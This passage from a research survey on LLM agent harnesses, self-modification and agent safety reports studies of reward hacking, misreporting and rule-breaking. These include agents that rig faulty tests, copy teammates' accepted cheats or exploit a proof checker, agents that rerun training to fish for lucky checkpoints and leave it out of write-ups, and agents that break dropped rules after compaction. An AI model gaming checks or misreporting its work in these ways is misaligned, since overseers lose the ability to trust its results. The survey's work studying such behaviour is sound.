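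Noise also misleads the search along the way, because a single good edit often has a small effect. In the model used by Liu and colleagues, an agent solves a task only if every capability the task requires works. If 10 of 100 capabilities are faulty and each task requires four, the agent solves about $0.9^4 = 65.6\%$ of tasks. Repairing one capability raises this to 68.6%, a gain of less than half the standard error of a score measured on 60 tasks. The system will therefore often pass over a useful repair in favour of a useless edit that scored well by chance.

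Pooling results across a clade reduces this noise. The Huxley system also uses a cautious estimate to choose its final agent, so an agent with 50 successes in 60 tests ranks above one with 9 in 10. The best way to correct the reported score is to test the chosen agent on tasks that the search never used.

### Other limits on improvement

More testing reduces noise, but halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks. Running 80 agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would take 40,000 attempts, five times as many as Huxley's largest run. The Mendel search on SWE-bench, with only 200 tests and 24 edits, took 96 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

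The fixed model also limits how much changing the harness can help. A better harness can let the model use more of its abilities, but once it does, further edits have less room to improve performance. The model also has to diagnose why an attempt failed and write a sensible repair. Liu and colleagues expect that a model with strong coding skills but weaker general reasoning could be worse at improving itself. Parts of the search are fixed too, since the Darwin system cannot change how it chooses parents or maintains its archive.

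The objective is also fixed, and the search selects only for what the benchmark measures. Making several attempts and picking the best raises the score, but also the cost of every task. Code can become harder to maintain, and safety can get worse, without affecting the score.

Some edits could amount to reward hacking. If an edit led an agent to routinely look up published fixes, as some agents did in Liu and Han's comparison, it would look like a major improvement and later generations would inherit it. In the Mendel experiments, agents had no network access during the search and could not see the private tests, which rules out this particular shortcut.

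### Agents that try to improve training

An agent that could find better training methods would no longer be limited by a fixed model. Agents already do well when the goal is a single number. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The AI company Prime Intellect reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting method and the human record. None of the models in the test found a fundamentally new method.

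*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

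On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But its method slowed training and achieved only 15% at equal training time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. The same statistical effect inflates the winner's score in an evolutionary search, but here the models' transcripts show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

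The agents were held back by more than a lack of ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several negative experiments, but neither matched the original result. The test covers only one innovation, and matching a published success is a demanding standard, because many human researchers with the same budget would also have found nothing.

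In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research with no fixed number to beat. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and more money for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

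The agents handled all the engineering, including repairing GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents responded poorly when experiments failed. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

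Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness alone probably doesn't explain them. The evidence covers only two research questions. The reviewers had also answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers.

Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. The different tasks may explain this, since agents are more tempted to cheat when they have a score to beat than when they are writing a paper. But agents can also misreport open-ended work. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 research problems. In 90 of the 135 submissions, the description didn't match what the code did, and 68 contained false claims of completed work. A system that used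 its own research reports as evidence for its next change would build on many errors.

Agents are improving quickly at shorter pieces of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

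Uneven progress limits how much agents can speed up research as a whole. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the Kirgis experiment, makes this point with Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a process. If agents made half of the work 100 times faster and the rest took as long as before, research would become only about twice as fast, since $1/(0.5 + 0.005) \approx 1.98$. The essay expresses doubt that progress on easily checked tasks alone would lead to explosive growth, though it describes its findings as tentative.

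### A component or a process?

Switching off self-modification leaves the agent's current success rate unchanged. The benefit depends on how many edits and tests follow, so self-modification has no single marginal contribution like the one Liu measured for tools. Researchers froze evolved harnesses before testing them on new models, and the gains remained. In an ablation, most of those gains would also count as contributions of other components. Removing the Darwin agent's improved editor, for example, would lower its score, and the loss would count as the contribution of tool use.

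Self-modification is therefore more accurately described as a process that acts on the components, as Ren and colleagues treat it. It also depends on them, because a parent uses its own tools and planning to make an edit and needs stored logs to learn from earlier attempts. Finding the cause of a failure in those logs is a form of credit assignment. A weakness in any of these can slow the improvement of all the others.

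Rate of improvement is a better measure of self-modification than success rate. On the SWE-bench subset, the Huxley system gained 3.2 percentage points per 100 CPU-hours and the Darwin system 1.1, although their final agents differed by only two tasks. These rates apply only to the runs that produced them, since gains usually become harder to find as the agent improves.

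## Alignment as a component and as a property of the whole system

A self-modifying agent keeps changes that raise its score, even changes its users would reject. Agents that never edit themselves can also do things nobody wanted. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) uses "misalignment" for cases where an agent pursues goals that diverge from its operators' intentions.

Developers can counter misalignment in the model, through training, or in the harness, by limiting permissions, writing rules and checking actions. Some researchers treat the harness measures as a layer that engineers can design separately. Others think alignment depends on the goals the model acquired in training and on everything that memory, tools and other agents add to its input.

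### The case for a separate layer

Seth Herd, a former computational neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment, made an early case for such a layer in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). Users give these agents their main goals in ordinary language, so they can also tell the agents to limit harm and accept correction. People can read much of the agents' planning because it is in English. Developers also wouldn't need a new kind of training, because the approach works with agents that companies are likely to build anyway.

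In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, Herd later proposed giving separate instances of the model different roles, so that one can review what another plans to do. He argues in *System 2 Alignment* (2025) that this would take almost no extra development effort, because developers need the same reviews to catch serious mistakes.

Soteria's monitor, which blocks tool calls that break a company's policy, is a strict version of such a layer. It applies the same rules whichever model proposes the call, but it can enforce only policies that someone has turned into logic. A rule in the prompt can cover much more, but it works only if it is still in the model's context and the model follows it. Herd wrote in 2023 that the harness would have to put alignment goals into the context often enough to guide the agent's behaviour.

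### The case that alignment depends on every part

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents inherit the structural problems of their language models, including misalignment and unpredictability. But an agent may fail even if its model is sound. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in the OpenClaw harness, reports that combining language, tools, memory and delegated authority creates new kinds of failure, even if the model is strong at isolated tasks.

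Herd makes a similar argument about learning. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), he imagines an agent that concludes that some animals or AI systems are people and stores this in its memory. Its instruction to be helpful and harmless to people stays the same, but the agent now applies it very differently. Developers would struggle to block such changes, because the agent stores these conclusions the same way it stores useful lessons about its job.

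Herd's position therefore falls between the two sides. He favours stacking several safety measures, and puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50%. Researchers can partly test whether a separate layer is enough by keeping the rules and the model fixed, changing another part of the agent, and checking whether the agent still follows the rules.

### When a summary drops a rule

Chen (2026) ran this kind of test on compaction in *Governance Decay*. In one scenario, a rule early in the session forbids emails to anyone outside the company. The agent does other work, the harness summarizes the history, and a user then asks the agent to email an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for a forbidden recipient, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

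The benchmark has nine such tasks. Five use rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on languages other than English. The other four use norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each task three times with each of seven models, for 189 runs per condition.

No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the agents broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given a rule, so compaction removed almost two thirds of the rules' effect. The violation rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a larger run with five of the models, the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

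Violations of organisation-specific rules rose by 50 points, and violations of the general norms by only 6. The design explains part of this gap, because Chen chose organisational rules that forbid normal, helpful actions. Once such a rule is removed, nothing discourages a model from taking the action, whereas training still discourages it from disclosing private data.

Violations occurred when the summary had dropped the rule. Three judge models voted on whether each of 81 compacted histories still contained the rule. Agents broke it in none of the 18 histories judged to contain it and in 40% of the other 63. GLM-5.1 followed the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, broke it 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and followed it every time after Chen added it back to the summary. This is good evidence that the missing rule, rather than the length of the history, caused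 the violations.

Chen separated the summarizer from the agent by having one model write the summary and another choose the action. The table shows the percentage of runs that broke an organisational rule, with 15 runs per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen's conclusion that the problem is "a property of the harness, not the model" is too strong. GLM's summaries kept violations low for every agent, but after a DeepSeek summary the rate varied from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. The summarizer is also a model, so a better one could reduce the problem.

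The 30% figure also reflects very short summaries. When Chen increased the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. In a separate test, though, repeated compaction raised violations from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

When the harness copied the rule back into the context after every compaction, violations returned to 0% for all seven models. The rule takes about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of similar actions that the rules allowed. Rules also survived in the system message, which many harnesses do not compact. These results support both views of alignment, because a change to memory management disabled a safety layer that had worked perfectly, but an engineer could repair it without retraining the model. The repair requires someone to identify the rule and mark it for keeping, which is harder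 for a preference that the user only implied.

### How safety changes as an agent learns

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens when an agent accumulates experience. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution", and they looked for it in an agent's memory, workflow, tools and weights.

For the memory test, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through SWE-bench Verified three times and drew strategies from its attempts. For the workflow test, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming problems. Neither process was meant to change the agent's safety. Shao and colleagues then gave both agents requests for harmful code. The last column shows the effect of adding an instruction, either to treat memories only as references or to consider safety when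 combining answers.

| Change to the agent | Response to harmful requests | Before (%) | After (%) | With added instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory of coding strategies | Wrote the harmful code | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Optimised workflow | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Optimised workflow | Wrote the harmful code | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

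The optimised workflow makes three independent attempts and combines them into one answer. In the cases that Shao and colleagues examined, it favoured the more detailed attempt, which is rarely a refusal. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time and the workflow preferred any real answer to a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of the time. The measured refusal rate of 5.6% is close to this, although refusals of the same request are probably not independent. Picking the best of several attempts can therefore weaken safety without making the model any less likely to refuse.

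The memory result could mean that the strategies taught the agent to persist with any coding request, or that a prompt full of coding advice makes a refusal less likely, whatever the advice is. Comparing the agent with and without the memory can't distinguish between these explanations.

A second memory test is closer to ordinary deployment. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In one, the agent had been rated highly for reassuring patients, and it told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the highly rated but harmful behaviour in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memory. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to elicit this behaviour, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

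The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, so the exact timing is unreliable.

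The tool results are weaker evidence of misevolution because the agents could have written the same insecure code without keeping any tools. Eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task led the agent to write a tool, and the second was a similar task where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. Reuse makes insecure code more harmful because one bad tool can affect many later tasks.

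Training can damage safety more deeply. Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe on every benchmark tested, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. A likely reason, given in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, is that catastrophic forgetting can erase safety training as well as abilities.

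In the post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), Subramani, Arike and colleagues, including Herd, consider what could happen if agents kept learning after deployment. An agent rewarded for sales might become manipulative, much as a salesperson can. An agent that notices a conflict between being helpful and being honest might adopt and save a general ranking of the two, which could then spread to other agents through shared memory. Such changes would be difficult to test for before release, because the tests would have to recreate months of connected experiences. They consider plain-text notes safer than changes to the weights, since people can read and delete the notes. So far these are mostly predictions, not observations of deployed agents.

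### Reward hacking

An agent that keeps every rule in view and never learns between tasks can still engage in reward hacking if the measure of success is faulty. Suppose 9% of a coding agent's attempts pass the tests honestly and 1% pass by producing only the output the tests expect. If training rewards every passing attempt, one in ten rewarded attempts is a cheat. If one of the tests is wrong, no honest attempt can pass, so every rewarded attempt is a cheat.

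Reward hacking doesn't require training. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds was using its memory to pursue ratings instead of good service. A model with no memory can also hack its reward within a single task if the prompt makes clear what the checker accepts.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested when agents reward hack and whether they copy it from each other. It ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it took part in. Most used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected value, as if a test for addition required 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct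 code that failed the test, or report the fault.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be labelled as accepted. When single agents' instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out. Vaid describes cheating as emerging spontaneously in teams, but the cause was not teamwork but an instruction that seemed to conflict with the rule.

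#### How cheating spread

After each round, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

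| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in every one.

A cheat in the record shows agents a method that works and suggests that the system permits it. Permission clearly matters, since a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. The method seems to matter too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

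Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on the next problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The notes therefore passed on little of the habit, which is somewhat reassuring about text memories, although these notes covered only one earlier task.

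Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads must depend heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so we can't infer from the high rates how common cheating is in ordinary work.

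The problem has also arisen without a planted cheat. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and a shared library. According to tbreak, one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and false solutions to the remaining problems spread through the library within 27 minutes. Other agents checked the solutions, objected and filed complaints. All 100 agents ran the same model, so the differences in their behaviour must have come from what each had seen and done, or from chance.

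These results favour the whole-system view. Vaid's agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating, yet changing the shared record raised the rate of cheating from a few percent to over 90%. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson also concludes that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members.

### Do more capable models help?

More capable models generally follow instructions better, which helps when the instructions are present and clear. But all seven models in *Governance Decay* already followed every rule in their context, so better summaries could have prevented the violations after compaction, but better instruction-following could not have.

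Capability has a less certain effect on reward hacking. The rate of cheating is roughly the chance that an agent finds a flaw in the score multiplied by the chance that it exploits a flaw it has found. For example, a model that finds a flaw in 5% of tasks and exploits 20% of those flaws cheats in 1% of tasks. If its successor finds flaws in 50% of tasks, it must exploit only 2% of them for the rate to stay at 1%. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a warning from Anthropic researchers that cheating could become more frequent as models get better at finding flaws, and that developers can rarely be sure they have caught every case.

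The comparisons between models suggest that training matters more than general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat even when the record contained a working cheat, so its honesty can't be due to failing to find one. In the memory tests by Shao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite its strong abilities, was the most likely to repeat harmful but highly rated behaviour, and GPT-5 was the least likely. These rankings may not hold in other settings. *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), cited by Vaid, reports that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

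Developers can train directly for alignment in agents. Anthropic reports that if a model first learns the written specification of its intended values, training on simple conversations can also improve its behaviour in complex agent tasks. Anthropic researchers found that adding one line to the instructions during reinforcement learning substantially reduced the spread from reward hacking to other kinds of misalignment. The added line does not fix the flawed scoring, so the model can still earn rewards without doing the work.

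## Whether larger and better-trained models relieve the bottlenecks

An agent may do better with a newer model for any of three reasons. The model may be larger or pretrained on more text. It may have had more post-training, such as reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Or its developer may have trained it in a particular harness, with that harness's tools and error messages. Gains from pretraining should carry over to other harnesses, but training on one set of tools may help little once those tools are renamed.

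Most comparisons of models mix these causes, because successive models usually differ in all three. Comparing two sizes from one model family comes closer to isolating pretraining, since developers tend to train the sizes in similar ways. Size helps in such comparisons. Larger models kept a running total for longer in the test by Sinha and colleagues, and Liu's components seemed to interfere less with each other in the larger Llama model. Few researchers can isolate pretraining fully, because repeating it costs too much. In 2026, several groups instead took one model, post-trained it themselves and varied the harness. Their experiments separate the effect of post-training from that of familiarity with a harness, but they don't test the effect of pretraining.

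### Post-training in different harnesses

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a game about household chores, adapted so that every action is a tool call. They built three harnesses. The bare one describes each tool in a single line and returns only the raw observation. The middle one also lists the tools that would currently work. The rich one adds long tool descriptions and a reminder of what the agent is carrying. Each result is an average of three training runs.

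The harness could matter more than model size. After training with GRPO, the 3B model in the rich harness beat the 7B model in the bare one by 14.1 percentage points. Adding the rich harness only after training recovered little of its benefit. The 7B model trained in the bare harness and then moved to the rich one scored 22.5 points lower than the 7B model trained in the rich one.

Kim and colleagues then changed the tool format, so that a call such as Go(receptacle="drawer 1") became ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1"). After this change, the 7B model trained with GRPO in the bare harness solved 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model without this training. With GiGPO, the success rate fell by 17.3 points in the rich harness, from 86.9% to 69.6%, and by 47.8 points in the bare one, where 81.2% of the model's calls had an invalid format. The rich harness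 also includes better explanations of the new tools at test time, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of its advantage comes from training. The models are small, and a frontier model trained on many tool formats would probably handle the change better.

Coding agents show a similar dependence. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, 2026) points out that developers have fine-tuned open models almost entirely on records of work in one harness, OpenHands. These models do well in OpenHands and much worse elsewhere, while the models they started from show no such gap. Liu and Han cite losses of up to 29 points from this effect. But when Thangarajah fine-tuned a model on a small set of planning-focused records from a single harness, it improved in other harnesses too.

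*Polar* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning system that lets a model train through any unmodified harness by recording the text that passes between the two. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's gains from this system ranged from 0.6 points in its own harness, Qwen Code, to 22.6 points in Codex, probably because the model could already use Qwen Code but still had to learn Codex.

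#### Training the model or changing the harness

*Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares how much the same small models, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, gain from training and from a better harness. One version trained the model with GRPO and kept the harness fixed. Another kept the model fixed and automatically generated many variants of the harness, each meant to repair a different kind of failure. Several language models then voted on which variant to use for each task. The table shows average success rates in percent.

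| Model and change | AppWorld (everyday apps) | SWE-Gym (software issues) | DBBench (databases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.9 | 17.5 | 56.9 |
| 4B, training only | 49.0 | 22.5 | 64.0 |
| 4B, new harnesses only | 45.4 | 23.8 | 66.8 |
| 9B, original | 39.7 | 20.6 | 60.2 |
| 9B, training only | 53.3 | 25.6 | 67.0 |
| 9B, new harnesses only | 50.1 | 27.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol, original harness | 76.3 | 47.5 | 68.9 |

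Training and new harnesses brought similar gains, and either one helped the 4B model more than replacing it with the untrained 9B model. With new harnesses, the 9B model did about as well as GPT-6-Sol, a frontier model, on the database tasks. It remained 20 points behind on the software tasks, so neither the harnesses nor this amount of training could replace a much stronger model there. The voting models may also have contributed some of their own knowledge.

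As the 4B model trained, some harness variants that had beaten the original harness fell behind it, and the ranking of variants could reverse. A harness tuned for an older model may therefore limit a newer model's performance.

Zhang and colleagues also used the variants during training. When every attempt at a task failed in the original harness, the model tried again in several variants and learned from those attempts. The resulting model beat an ordinarily trained one even when it was back in the original harness. It had apparently learned to do on its own some of what the variants had helped it do.

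Training cannot absorb everything in this way. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that trains a coding model with written skills as guidance while a second model revises the harness's tools and hooks (programs that run automatically at set points). The gains from the written skills remained after the researchers removed the skills, but the agent still needed the new tools and hooks to perform at its best. This makes sense because a model can learn written advice through training, but it still cannot replace a program that does work outside it.

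### Small differences between finished harnesses

There is only weak evidence that models work best in their developer's own harness, as they should if post-training often ties a model to one harness. In METR's comparison, neither Claude Code nor Codex brought a significant gain, and with GPT-5, Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5% of the resampled results. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens, in case the smaller budget was holding it back, barely changed the preliminary result.

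The test has limits. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better there. Both commercial harnesses are designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

Liu and Han provide the best evidence on how much a finished harness matters, because they also reran each model without changing anything. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% confidence interval −0.9 to +1.2). On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the model altered the outcome of 26% of tasks, twice the share for changing the harness or rerunning the same setup. Agents with the same model also edited about the same files whichever harness they used.

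Results varied much more across models than across harnesses. Depending on the harness, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15.

The reruns show how easily one could mistake chance for a harness effect. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have counted as statistically significant if that had been the only run. Small task sets are even less reliable. With 45 tasks, a test detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

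Harnesses differed more in cost than in success rate. The instructions and tool definitions that accompany every step take about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Liu and Han also cite a study of one harness whose token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases without a significant gain in score.

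### Do stronger models need less from the harness?

Hu and colleagues tested this with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, which they ranked by published coding scores. Each model worked in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, which has many more components. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular: OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model, helped the middle ones more, and added only 0.6 points for the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

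On larger and more open-ended tasks, the trend went the other way. In a sample of 70 tasks from ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a whole program, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised the score of Qwen3.7-Max by 8.8 points and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 7.3. On GitTaskBench, which has 54 varied tasks that require using an existing code repository, OpenCode likewise helped only from Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 onwards.

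One explanation is that a complex harness makes up for mistakes, which helps weak models more, and offers extra ways to work, which only a capable model can use. Bug fixes usually involve a few functions in a few files, so a strong model has little use for the extra options. They are more useful for rebuilding a program, which requires exploration, testing and many separate parts. Developers may also have trained recent models specifically on bug fixing, as Hu and colleagues suggest. In that case, post-training rather than greater general ability would explain why those models need less help fixing bugs.

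The sizes of these effects are uncertain. A 2.67-point advantage on 300 tasks is a difference of only eight tasks. The newer models also differ from the older ones in pretraining and post-training, so the trend can't be attributed to either.

Two studies of general office and research tasks disagree about the effect of model strength. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores had scores that varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models. It was 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose.

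But these average scores include partial credit, and the share of tasks that an agent fully completed was more sensitive to the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, yet its share of fully completed tasks varied by 9.1 points across harnesses. That difference matters to a user who needs both a report and a spreadsheet to be fully correct.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but the results contradicted this. The study ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, had a gap of 28 points between its best and worst harness on the harder questions, after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and a gap of 3 points on the easier questions.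 GPT-5.5 had gaps of 4 and 6 points.

Opus did worst on the harder questions in the plain ReAct harness, which had a different web tool from the other two. The 28-point gap therefore reflects the combined effect of the tools and how the harness organised the work. But GPT-5.5's gaps were small, which suggests that Opus isn't sensitive to the harness simply because it is a strong model.

### Why other comparisons find large differences

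Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model when tasks are long and the models are of similar strength. They tested three models in three harnesses they built, with two runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness doesn't retry failed calls or compress the context. The improved one does both, and the full one also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

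| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of the scores along each row, which reflects the harness, and down each column, which reflects the model. The average variance was 18.48 for the harness and 2.37 for the model, a ratio of 7.8. Variance is measured in squared points, so the typical spread in points was about 2.8 times as large for harnesses as for models.

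This ratio depends heavily on the choice of models, and the researchers picked these three because they had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. If the third model had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the variance due to the harness would have stayed the same, but the variance due to the model would have risen to about 104, or 5.6 times that of the harness. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to models of comparable strength. Their result is useful to a developer choosing among the leading models, but it provides little evidence about the benefit of replacing a weak model.

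The study also counts six reversals in the ranking of models between harnesses. These are weak evidence, because with two runs on 100 tasks, chance alone can easily produce differences of 2 to 5 points between models. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness are harder to explain by chance, but some of that gain may come from the limit of 50 steps per task. In the runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per hard task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. A harness that saves steps has a larger advantage under a tight limit than when the agent has time to recover.

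#### A wide range of models

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reached the opposite conclusion with a much wider range of models. They ran eight models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task. They tested each model in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its developer's own harness. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the range of effects across models (0.451) was 5.2 times the range across harnesses (0.087).

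A small model and a frontier model naturally differ more than two harnesses built by competent engineers. Each model also ran in only two harnesses, so the study would miss many unusual pairings of model and harness. But its conclusion doesn't depend on a few tasks. Shi and colleagues found that wrong facts, faulty algorithms and failures on hidden tests were the most common problems for frontier models in both kinds of harness, and a different harness would not by itself supply the missing knowledge or reasoning.

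#### Particular pairings

Li and colleagues found some of the largest differences among strong models. They paired five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude Code and Codex with their developers' own models. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the ranking of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra depended on the harness. In OpenHands, Claude solved 57.1% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2%. In PI, a light harness, Claude solved 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3%.

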